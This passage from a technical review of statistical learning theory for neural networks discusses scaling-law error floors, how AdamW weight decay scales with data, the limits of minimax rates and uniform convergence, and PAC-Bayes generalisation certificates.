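These results support the balance between errors more directly. With 256 examples and a depth of four, the excess risk for the square-root and additive targets first fell and then rose as the network widened. The excess risk for the logistic target rose from the start, presumably because even a small network could represent that function. With 1,024 examples, many combinations of width and depth performed about equally well.

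In a second test, with a sharper prediction, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on random walks over a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. At each step the walker moves to a neighbouring node chosen at random, and the model has to predict the next node. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and this loss cannot fall below the entropy of the walk.

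When moves are predicted by counting how often each one occurs, the excess loss falls as 1/n after n observed moves. Two-layer transformers improved more slowly, with an average exponent of 0.75 on a graph of 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, and 0.68 on one of 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links. At an exponent of 0.75, halving the excess loss takes 2.5 times as much data, compared with twice as much for counting. Optimisation error may explain part of the gap, because the transformers saw each walk once, so a larger sample also meant more training steps.

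The measured slopes matched the predicted ones in the solvable models described earlier, where the predictions were for the actual target rather than the hardest target in a class.

### The error floor on real tasks

On real tasks nobody knows the best predictor, so researchers can plot only the total loss. Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that test error fell roughly as a power of the amount of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for large language models in 2020, with an exponent for data of just under 0.1. Their formula included no minimum loss, so it implied that the loss would approach zero as the data grew.

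Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor in 2022. Their formula, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained, is

loss = E + A/W^a + B/n^r,

where W is the number of weights and n is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so n is not quite the sample size of the theorems. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, interpret E as the unpredictability of language, the second term as the cost of a model that is too small, and the third as the cost of too little data. E thus plays the part of the noise variance and A/W^a that of the approximation error, while the last term combines estimation and optimisation error.

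The floor has a large effect on the fitted exponent. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes a refit of the Chinchilla runs with E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43 and r = 0.3658. For a very large model, these values give a loss of 2.88 at a billion tokens and 2.01 at a hundred billion. Someone who knew only these two losses would get the following exponents:

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent |
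|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 1.70 | 0.29 |
| 1.82 | 0.37 |
| 1.95 | 0.58 |

If the fit leaves out the floor, the exponent is almost five times too small, and it keeps falling as the curve approaches the true floor. Setting the floor only 7 per cent too high raises the exponent by more than half. Barkeshli and colleagues show the same effect on real runs, where leaving out the floor in fits of loss against model size for six published language models almost halved the exponent and made the fit much worse. They conclude that a correct scaling curve should look bent on logarithmic axes.

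Fitting the floor together with the exponent does not solve the problem, because the data often determine the floor poorly. Schaipp fitted a related formula to two other collections of training runs, and for one of them the best-fitting floor was close to zero, which is impossible because text cannot be predicted perfectly. The formula is also only approximate. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they dropped two outliers.

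Their own two-layer transformers had a mean data exponent of 0.51 on web text. When they replaced the web text with text from simpler sources, the exponent was 0.46 for text generated by a two-layer transformer, 0.47 for a one-layer transformer, and 0.55 for a table of word-pair frequencies. The exponent hardly changed, although the estimated entropy of the text rose from 3.2 to 5.4. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the architecture and the data may change the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents, which would explain this stability. For imperfectly trained models, it derives an exponent of 1/3 from the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. The values of 0.68 and 0.75 on random graphs are hard to reconcile with one exponent for all data.

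It is also hard to infer the cause of an exponent from its measured value. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) analyses a learner that only memorises. Suppose situation k occurs with probability proportional to 1/k². After n examples, the learner has seen most situations with probability above 1/n, which are about the first √n. The remaining situations have a total probability of about 1/√n, so the error falls with exponent 1/2. This exponent is close to the value for web text, but it arises here without smoothness or a balance of errors.

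If all situations are equally common, the same memorising learner has an exponential curve. The moves in the random walks on the larger graph were almost equally common, yet a power law fitted the transformers' loss about 24 times better, by mean squared error, than an exponential did. This is probably because the model has to estimate each move's probability, which it can't do from seeing the move once.

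### Regression with almost no noise

The proved exponents never exceed 1 for noisy data, but they can for noiseless data, as in the kernel results above. Experiments on noiseless data have also found exponents above 1. Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, trained networks to recover three physical parameters of a simulated magnetic material from images of its magnetic pattern. The correct values are the simulator's settings, so they contain no measurement error.

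The sample size ran from 224 to 114,688 images. The test loss at each size was the geometric mean over 20 networks trained from different random starts, because a few badly trained small networks distorted the ordinary mean. For fully connected networks with three hidden layers, the data exponent ranged from 0.8 to 2.3, depending on the parameter and the network size. It mostly rose with network size, as expected if approximation error flattens the curves of the small networks. A residual network and a vision transformer, two architectures designed for images, had exponents in a similar range. With an exponent of 2, halving the loss takes 1.4 times as much data, compared with 6.6 times at the Chinchilla value of 0.37.

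The power law held up to about 28,000 images. Beyond that, the loss for one parameter fluctuated near 0.0000002, a floor set by the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, and the losses for the other two fell more slowly than before.

With a fixed learning rate, the larger networks gave erratic curves, and a power law over the whole range appeared only when Čadež and Kim lowered the learning rate during training. Neither a penalty on the squared weights nor dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the scaling more consistent.

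### Weight decay as an averaging window

Most experiments on how regularisation should change with n concern weight decay in AdamW, a widely used optimiser. For every weight, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square to get an update u, which is typically of order 1 however large the gradient is. With learning rate η, each step is then

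new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − ηu.

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, point out that AdamW's weight update has the form of a running average. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, an update made k steps ago has since shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)^k, or about exp(−kηλ). The current weights are therefore proportional to an average of past updates over about the last 1/(ηλ) steps.

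One pass over the data, called an epoch, takes n/B steps when each step uses a batch of B examples. Measured in epochs, the window is

τ = B/(ηλn), and so λ = B/(ητn).

If the best window is always the same number of epochs, the best λ falls as 1/n at fixed η and B. Suppose that it is one epoch, with the batch size of 100 and the initial learning rate of 0.001 that Wang and Aitchison used for images:

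| Training images | Steps per epoch | λ for a one-epoch window |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 800 | 1.25 |
| 320,000 | 3,200 | 0.31 |
| 1,280,000 | 12,800 | 0.078 |

Someone who kept λ = 1.25 for the largest data set would be averaging over only a sixteenth of an epoch.

The prediction was tested on ResNet-18, which is a residual network, and on a vision transformer, using subsets of 80,000 to 1.28 million shrunken photographs from the ImageNet collection. Training on each subset lasted 100 epochs, at values of λ between 0.001 and 1,000 and with three random seeds. The best λ fell steeply as the data grew, while the best window in epochs stayed fairly stable. The result was similar for a language model with 124 million weights, trained for about four epochs on a quarter, a half and all of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This test is much weaker, because each setting had only one run and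 the experiment could barely separate a 1/n rule from a 1/√n rule. The data grew only fourfold and the tested values of λ were powers of 2, so the first rule predicts a change of two grid steps and the second a change of one.

### Why AdamW's exponent differs from the proved ones

The 1/n rule reduces λ faster as n grows than most of the proved schedules do. For a function of ten inputs with two derivatives, the weight-norm theory gave λ of order n^(-0.61), so 16 times as much data divides λ by about 5, compared with 16 under the 1/n rule. The two results are compatible because λ serves a different purpose in each.

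In the theorems, λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised relative to the training loss, so multiplying the loss by ten would require a tenfold larger λ to give the same fit. In AdamW, division by the gradient's typical size cancels this factor and leaves u practically unchanged, so the same λ produces the same training run. AdamW's weight decay is not the gradient of any fixed penalty added to the loss.

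Normalisation layers widen the difference. They rescale the signals inside a network, so multiplying the weights that feed into them by a constant leaves the output unchanged. A penalty on the size of such weights would not restrict the function, because the weights could shrink towards zero without worsening the fit. Wang and Aitchison prove that when a whole network has this property, only two quantities determine the functions that AdamW passes through during training: the product ηλ at each step and the size of the learning rate relative to the initial weights. Changing λ matters only because it changes the averaging window.

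The factor 1/n in the predicted λ arises because, at a fixed batch size and number of epochs, the number of steps grows in proportion to n, so each step must shrink the weights less to keep the total shrinkage per epoch the same. If the batch size also grows in proportion to n, the number of steps per epoch stays constant, and so does the predicted λ.

Batch size distinguishes the two kinds of λ, because it affects the best AdamW decay but not the minimiser of a penalised loss. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 610 million weights on a fixed amount of text at different batch sizes. The best λ rose in proportion to batch size across the range from 63 to 2,016 sequences.

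### Tests of the 1/n rule

Bergsma and colleagues dispute the other half of the rule, that the window should be a constant fraction of the run. They trained hundreds of language models on a single pass over the text, with between 20 and 1,280 tokens per weight. The best fraction fell as about the inverse square root of the number of tokens per weight, and the fit also predicted the best window for runs with up to a thousand times more computation than the small ones. If the fraction falls as n^(-1/2) for a model of fixed size, then λ = B/(ητn) falls only as n^(-1/2). The window still gets longer in absolute terms, but 16 times more data makes it 4 times longer rather than 16.

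Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, keep the window at a constant fraction of the run but divide the change between two settings. When the run gets longer at a fixed batch size, they lower both η and λ in proportion to n^(-1/2). For 16 times as much data, with the same model and batch size, the three recommendations are:

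| Source | Learning rate η | λ | Product ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Aitchison | unchanged | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | divided by 4 | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | unchanged | divided by 4 | divided by 4 |

An exponent for λ therefore means little unless one also knows how η changed. The two exponents of 1/2 come from counting steps, so they do not support the penalty theorems.

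Other sweeps also indicate that λ should fall with n, but they do not establish how fast. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found a best value of 0.6 for a model with a billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight. At 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 beat 0.3 and 1.0. At the same learning rate and batch size, the 1/n rule would predict 0.09 for the longer run, and the square-root rule 0.23. The result fits 1/n somewhat better, but it comes from one model and three values of λ. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), most runs with λ = 0.5 beat those with 0.1, except in the longest runs, on 16.8 billion tokens.

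The averaging window also helps to transfer λ between models of different sizes. The usual recipe lowers η as a network gets wider, so keeping ηλ constant requires a larger λ. Wang and Aitchison confirmed this for ResNet-18 and small language models. *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to graph networks, and the settings transferred well. These results support the averaging picture but do not test how λ depends on n.

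### What weight decay does in a single pass

Large language models are often trained on each piece of text only once. Because every batch is new to the model, the loss on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The model also has little chance to fit the noise in particular examples, so weight decay is mostly not needed for its original purpose of limiting overfitting.

Tuning λ usually helps only a little. In the 610-million-weight model of Bergsma and colleagues, replacing the default λ of 0.1 with the best value lowered the test loss from 2.595 to 2.579 at the smallest batch size and from 2.923 to 2.891 at the largest. At an intermediate batch size, tuning made no difference. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports no significant gain from weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps on a billion tokens. Han, Bordt and colleagues found that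 values below 0.1 hardly affected the loss, while a value of 10 made it much worse. In the weight-norm bounds, the danger was instead a λ that was too small, which let in noise.

The remaining benefits concern optimisation. Averaging updates over a window cancels some of the randomness from small batches. But decay also pulls the weights away from the minimum of the loss. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) illustrates this with the loss (a/2)(w − c)². Plain gradient descent with constant decay converges to w = ac/(a + λ) instead of c, the same shrinkage error as in ridge regression. Muon, a newer optimiser, limits how much each update can stretch any input, so with constant decay the weight matrix cannot stretch inputs by more than a fixed multiple of 1/λ, even if the best matrix would.

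Apte therefore multiplies the weight decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak, so the decay fades towards the end of training. He tested this on language models with 72 to 930 million weights and about 600 tokens for each weight in use. With λ = 0.1 in both versions, the largest model matched the ordinary run's best loss after 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

This comparison changes the total amount of decay as well as its timing. When the learning rate follows the usual cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, the fading version applies about 73 per cent as much total decay. A default λ of 0.1 may also be too strong for such long runs, if the trend Bergsma and colleagues found for AdamW carries over to Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tunes the decay separately for each schedule and attributes most of the gain to the untuned baseline. A small advantage remains after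 this tuning, and it grows with model size.

The best λ also depends on what the model is for. Han, Bordt and colleagues trained their models further on reasoning tasks after the main training run. The models that performed best after this further training had used λ = 1.0 in the main run at 20 tokens per weight, and λ = 0.3 at 140 tokens per weight. Both values were at least as high as those that minimised the loss after the main run, so some models with a worse test loss at that point performed better after further training.

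### Repeated data

Overfitting returns when a model reads the same text many times. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with 15 million to a billion weights on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, predicted too low a loss, and the gap grew with every repetition. Their simplest correction adds one term,

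P × R × W/U,

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes and P is a fitted coefficient. The ratio of weights to data is the same one that sets the estimation error in the weight-counting bounds. More detailed versions of the formula suggest that the cost rises faster than in proportion to W/U and to R.

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 per cent. But strong decay does better than the standard setting only once the computing budget is large enough for overfitting to matter.

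Other studies found larger best values. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best λ was 1.6 for a model with 300 million weights trained for 16 epochs, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion weights trained for 8 epochs. Without this tuning, the larger model would have looked worse than the smaller one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that the best λ rises with the number of epochs, reaching 1.6 for a model with 30 million weights.

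A constant window in epochs does not explain this increase, because at a given learning rate and batch size it ties λ to the number of distinct examples, not the number of passes. With heavy repetition, AdamW's decay behaves more like the penalty in the theorems, at least in direction, because it has to be stronger when the model has more opportunity to fit noise.

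## What a proved rate cannot show

Trained networks seldom matched the proved exponents in the experiments above, but none of the experiments refuted a theorem. A bound of the form C·n^(-r) is an upper limit on the error for the worst function in a class, and its constant is usually unknown, so it is compatible with many learning curves.

### The size of the constant

The constant C often grows with the number of inputs d, and it can grow exponentially in proofs that cut the input cube into cells. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* compares two bounds on how closely a ReLU network can approximate a function of smoothness α. The older bound, from Lu and colleagues (2021), contains the factor 84(α+1)^d·8^α. The paper's own bound uses a more careful count of the partial derivatives, and its factor grows only as a power of d. For α = 2 and functions whose values and derivatives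 are at most 1, that factor is 72d².

| Inputs d | Older factor | Newer factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 million | 7,200 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^51 | 720,000 |
| 20,531 | about 10^9,800 | 30 billion |

A bound on excess risk contains the square of this factor. With ten inputs and a network of fixed width, the approximation part of the newer bound is about 52 million times n^(-2/7). Predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of at most 1, so the bound is not useful until n exceeds about 10^27. With the older factor, the threshold would be about 3 × 10^59. The noise part of the bound also contains (log n)^8, which is 1.3 billion when n is one million.

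The last row of the table is a typical genomic data set, with 20,531 measurements for each of 801 samples. Even a constant of 1 would not help, because the power of n is 801^(-4/20,535), or 0.999. Only further structure can make such a problem learnable. If the inputs lie exactly on a smooth surface of dimension d*, the exponent depends on d* instead of d, and the constant grows only linearly with d. But the constant also contains the factor (6/τ)^(2d*), where τ is small if the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself. With τ = 1 and d* = 9, this factor is about 10^14. Estimates of the dimension of three standard image collections range from 9 to 43. For α = 2, halving the error would take about 10 times as much data at dimension 9 and 3,400 times as much at dimension 43.

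The constants in upper bounds come from the proofs, and the actual error may be far smaller than the bound. Lower bounds have unknown constants too, so at a realistic sample size n they may rule out very little. Exact calculations on solvable models avoid this problem, but only for the data those models describe.

### The hardest function in the class

A minimax rate describes the functions on which every method does badly. For Stone's rate, these are functions with or without a small bump in each cell of a grid, and the grid gets finer as n grows. With ten inputs and α = 2, the cells are about 0.37 wide at a million examples and 0.27 at a hundred million. The lower bound therefore uses different functions at different sample sizes, and a fixed target need not be hard to estimate at any sample size.

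The target may also lie outside the class the theorem assumes. A theorem for α = 2 gives no guarantee for a function with a jump, although a network may fit it well.

Oracle inequalities are the best answer to both problems. Yang and Zhou's inequality for penalised networks compares the fitted network with every network of limited weight norm, whatever bounded function generated the data. Its approximation term measures the distance from that function to those networks, and if the function is itself a small network, the bound improves without any change to the proof. In practice, it remains unknown how well networks of a given norm approximate the true function.

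Some lower bounds do not depend on the worst case at all, such as the saturation limit on kernel ridge regression.

### Random labels

Many bounds on estimation error rely on uniform convergence, which means that the largest gap between training loss and risk over the set F of allowed networks goes to zero as the sample size n grows.

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on image collections whose labels they had replaced with random ones, and the networks fitted the random labels easily. With ten equally common classes, a network that has memorised random labels has zero training error and a test error of 90 per cent. The same architecture trained on the true labels also reaches zero training error, but its test error is low. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the sample size and the training error has the same value in both cases, so it cannot guarantee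 a test error below 90 per cent.

This experiment rules out an explanation based on F alone, but not bounds that also use a property of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, which may be larger after training on random labels. It is also consistent with the classical result that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability concerns all distributions, whereas the puzzle is why one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

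### A classifier that generalises without uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, began by testing two published bounds that depend on the norms of the weight matrices and their distance from the starting values. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99 per cent of the training data by a wide margin. The test error fell as n^(-0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to less than a third, while the bounds grow more than sixfold. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

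They then constructed a problem in which no bound based on uniform convergence can work. Each input has two parts. The first is a short vector, 2u for one class and −2u for the other, where u has length 1/√n. The second is a vector of D noise coordinates whose squares add up to about 32, with D much larger than n. The classifier is linear, starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example.

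The output on any input is then the sum of two terms. The short vector adds exactly 4 in the correct direction, and the noise coordinates add their overlap with the noise of all the training examples. On a new input, this overlap is random with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 for a thousand examples and a million noise coordinates, so the noise outweighs the signal on only about 0.004 per cent of new inputs. On a training input, the noise also overlaps with itself, which adds another 32 in the correct direction and makes the training error zero.

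Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, changes the output to 4 − 32 = −28 in the correct direction, so the classifier gets every example wrong. But because the noise is symmetric, the reversed data set is exactly as likely as the original.

A uniform-convergence bound may fail on a small share δ of all data sets, but these must be the same data sets for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all data sets, the bound holds on both the data set and its reversed version. It must therefore hold for a classifier with a small test error ε on a data set where that classifier's error is 100 per cent, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. This is true even if F contains only classifiers that training produces, all with a test error below ε.

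Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the test error fell as n^(-0.5). When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, even when it had trained on about 60,000 points. Its decision boundary was accurate almost everywhere but bent around the training points.

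### Restricting the comparison

Three kinds of reply keep uniform convergence but apply it to a smaller or different set of predictors.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replace the trained classifier with a surrogate that retains less information about the data. In one example, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the classifier errs on the exact opposite of each training input and nowhere else. With 40 digits and 1,000 examples, its error is at most one in a billion. The surrogate drops the first k digits of every training input and averages over all their possible values. Its average risk is the same as the classifier's, and uniform convergence holds for the set of surrogates. The bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.007 with k = 20 and about 0.000005 with k = 30. The method needs a surrogate that stays close to the trained network,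 and there is no general way to construct one for deep networks.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only predictors that fit the training data exactly and have a limited norm. The reversed data set then causes no trouble, because the classifier does not fit it. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove that every exact fit with norm at most B has a risk of at most about

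B²T/n,

where T is the total variance of the inputs. To fit the noise, the smallest exact fit needs a norm of roughly ‖w‖ + σ√(n/T), where w is the true coefficient vector and σ² the noise variance. Inserting this for B gives

(σ + ‖w‖√(T/n))².

If T/n goes to zero and the inputs vary in enough directions, the risk approaches σ², the lowest possible value. The norm grows like √n, as it does in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, but the bound does not. This recovers the known conditions for benign overfitting in this setting. The result depends on the leading factor being 1, since a factor of 2 would leave an apparent excess risk of σ² at every n. Koehler and colleagues prove it only for Gaussian inputs and linear predictors, and the simplest version approaches its limit at the slow rate n^(-1/4). *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends the argument to predictors that do not fit the data exactly, including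 those from regularised regression, with a bound that adjusts to both the norm and the training error.

The third reply is the localised argument behind Yang and Zhou's rate for networks with weight decay, where λ limits the norm of the fit. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their results do not rule out uniform convergence for training with weight decay. They studied training without it because unregularised networks also generalise well, which the rate theorems for penalised networks do not explain.

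### Easy to approximate but hard to learn

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that even when a network with W weights can represent f accurately, finding those weights can take far more than W examples.

The class contains every function f on the d-dimensional cube that, for every W, some ReLU network with at most W non-zero weights can approximate to within W^(-k) at every point. When k is large, small networks are very accurate. The data are exact values of f. The method may choose where to sample, use random numbers and take unlimited computing time, but it must work for every function in the class.

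If error is measured as the largest error at any point, no method can guarantee an exponent above 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, however large k is. With ten inputs, reaching an error of 0.1 then takes on the order of 10 billion examples. If the depth of the approximating networks is unlimited, no method can guarantee a positive exponent.

Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that the best exponent for the root-mean-square error is at most 3/2. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) lowered this limit to 1/2 + 1/d. The excess risk is a squared error, so its limit is 1 + 2/d, or 1.2 for ten inputs. Grohs and Voigtlaender also proved that some method achieves an exponent of k/(k+1) for the squared error, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. For k = 10 and ten inputs, the squared approximation error falls as W^(-20), but the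 best exponent in the number of examples lies between 0.91 and 1.2.

The newer proof uses the gaps between sample points. However one places n points, at least half of the cube lies further than n^(-1/d)/4 from each of them in some coordinate. A small ReLU network can produce a narrow bump that fits into such a gap. The sampled values are then all zero whether the bump points up, points down or is absent, so the method returns the same answer in every case and must be wrong by about the size of the bump in at least one. The bump covers about 1/n of the cube, and the class's limit on steepness allows it a height of at least about n^(-1/d). The squared error is therefore at least about n^(-2/d) × 1/n.

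Polynomials have no such gap, because the number of samples needed to fit a smooth function matches the number of coefficients that describe it. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that the limits they prove persist qualitatively if one also caps the squared size of the weights, so weight decay does not remove them.

The limit of 1 + 2/d hardly matters for noisy data, where proved exponents do not exceed 1, but it does matter for noiseless data, such as the output of simulators. Networks trained on a simulated magnetic material had measured exponents of up to 2.3. This does not contradict the limit, because one target can be much easier to learn than the worst function in the class. Grohs and Voigtlaender likewise limit their conclusion to cases where all one knows about f is that networks approximate it well. Extra assumptions, such as smoothness or a small weight norm, can make better guarantees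 possible.

### No bound is tight everywhere

A valid bound can still be far above the true error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether any bound computed from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every training method and every distribution.

Let V be the VC dimension of the networks, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are V such points, all equally likely, and the sample size n is V/2, so that training never sees at least half of them. Some network h fits the sample perfectly. If h was picked arbitrarily from the networks that do so, it is wrong on about half of the unseen points, and its error is at least about 1/4. But h may also be the function that generated the labels, in which case its error is zero. The training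 set and h are identical in the two cases, so the bound is too, and it must be off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that this happens in about half of all cases. The inputs can be ordinary photographs, as long as nothing restricts how the labels relate to them.

Knowing the training method helps only in part. Gastpar and colleagues study functions that add up multiples of the inputs in arithmetic modulo 11, which gives 11 possible labels. Any two such functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a method that returns one of them is either perfect or wrong 91 per cent of the time. Suppose the method succeeds whenever the true function is in a favoured subset. When the true function is outside that subset, the sample can look the same as one from a favoured function, and the method returns a favoured function. Any estimate of its error is then off by 0.45 with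 a probability above 0.4. A method that learns some functions well from few examples therefore cannot have a bound that is tight for all the functions.

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may doubt that their definition of over-parameterised fits real cases, or may hold that a bound needs to be tight only where people use it. They recommend that every bound state the distributions or training methods for which it is meant to be tight. Their results do not rule out rate theorems, because those theorems already state a class of targets. However, n examples cannot confirm that the target belongs to that class.

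The limit does not apply to a validation set, because a validation set uses additional data. With 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95 per cent confidence. Gastpar and colleagues regard this as a measurement that gives little insight into why a method generalises.

### Certificates for one trained network

Some bounds give a number for a particular trained network instead of a rate. The simplest version starts from a code that assigns a string of bits to every possible network, fixed before anyone looks at the data. If the trained network takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ

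error rate ≤ training error rate + √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For a network chosen in advance, the chance that its error rate exceeds its training error rate by t is at most exp(−2nt²). The proof assigns each network a failure probability of δ·2^(-L). These sum to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all networks at once, regardless of how training selects one.

If a network trained on 60,000 images compresses to 1,000 bytes, its error is guaranteed to be at most about 21.5 percentage points above its training error. For VGG-19, trained on 1.2 million photographs, this margin falls below 100 percentage points only if the network compresses to less than about 3.5 million bits, or one bit for every 41 weights. Most of the effort therefore goes into finding short descriptions of networks. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a network drawn at random from a distribution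 that training chooses. They replace description length with a measure of how far that distribution is from a prior, which is a distribution fixed in advance.

A guarantee on a network's performance is called non-vacuous if it is better than random guessing. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds of 16 to 22 per cent on a two-class version of a standard handwritten-digit dataset, where the test error was about 3 per cent. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues guaranteed an error below 96.5 per cent on ImageNet, where guessing gives 99.9 per cent. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of about 58 per cent on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, and about 17 per cent when they used part of the training data to choose the prior, which is close to holding data out. In 2024 they guaranteed a loss below about 12 bits per token for a language model the size of GPT-2, compared with 15.6 bits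 for uniform guessing.

Recent work on language models mostly shortens what the bound has to describe:

- *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses models with the help of training data that they generate themselves. For models trained once on two billion tokens, its bounds improved with model size, as the true test loss did. They also beat an idealised version of the earlier approach, which stored each weight in a few bits.
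- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from a model that already exists, so the code has to describe only the change that further training made.
- *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimised prompt and leaves the weights alone. Its prior has to be informative. With 1,000 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt would take 830 bits under a uniform code and add about 0.54 to the error bound. A code that needed only 3 bits per token would add 0.23.

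*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) extends the method to models that grade the output of others.

These certificates require neither smoothness nor a global minimiser, so they apply where most rate theorems do not. But they may cover only a compressed or randomised version of the network. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights gives a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but that bound does not carry over to the original classifier.

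A certificate does not give a rate either, because no theorem predicts how L grows with n. The added term would fall as n^(-1/2) if L stayed constant, and would not fall if L grew in proportion to n. If L grew like the best weight count for ten inputs and two derivatives, which is n^(5/7), the term would fall as n^(-1/7), an exponent half that of the excess risk. A certificate also bounds the total error, including noise, so without knowing the noise level one cannot tell how much of the error more data could remove.

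### Independent data from one distribution

Nearly all these results, including the certificates in their simplest form, assume independent examples from a single distribution. If a data set contains ten copies of every example, its effective size is a tenth of its nominal size n, and a bound proportional to n^(-2/7) is too low by a factor of about 1.9. Milder dependence can be harmless, as in Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer's theorem for sequences whose dependence fades exponentially.

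A change of distribution after training can weaken the guarantee. If f stays the same and no kind of input becomes more than ρ times as common, the excess risk is at most ρ times what it was under the old distribution, so the bound keeps its exponent but has a larger constant. For example, ρ is 50 if a type of image makes up 1 per cent of the training data and half of the images in use. If the training data contained no such images, ρ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for them. When f itself changes, such as when a label takes on a new meaning, more of the old data cannot remove the resulting error.

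### What rates do show

A claim that one method learns faster than another is sound when there is a proved upper bound on the faster method's error and a proved lower bound on the slower method's error over the same class. Such bounds exist for networks and linear methods on the variation space, where the exponents for ten inputs are 0.57 and at most 0.23. Two upper bounds are not enough, because the smaller exponent may only reflect a cruder proof, as it did with Yang and Zhou's first bound. Even when the comparison is sound, the sample size at which the faster method becomes more accurate depends on the constants. If the constant in the network's error were ten times larger than the linear method's, the network would overtake the linear method at about 1,000 examples, and if it were a hundred times larger, at about 950,000.

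Rates also show whether to raise or lower a tuned λ for a new sample size, and the unknown constant in the formula for λ cancels in the rescaling. In the noisy problems covered here, the weight on a penalty added to an averaged loss should fall as the sample grows.

Minimax lower bounds are the most general results because they hold for every method, including architectures not yet invented, whether or not training succeeds. When a network learns much faster than Stone's rate, its target must be easier than the worst functions in the class. A lower bound for a single method can show that tuning cannot fix its slow rate, as saturation does for kernel ridge regression.
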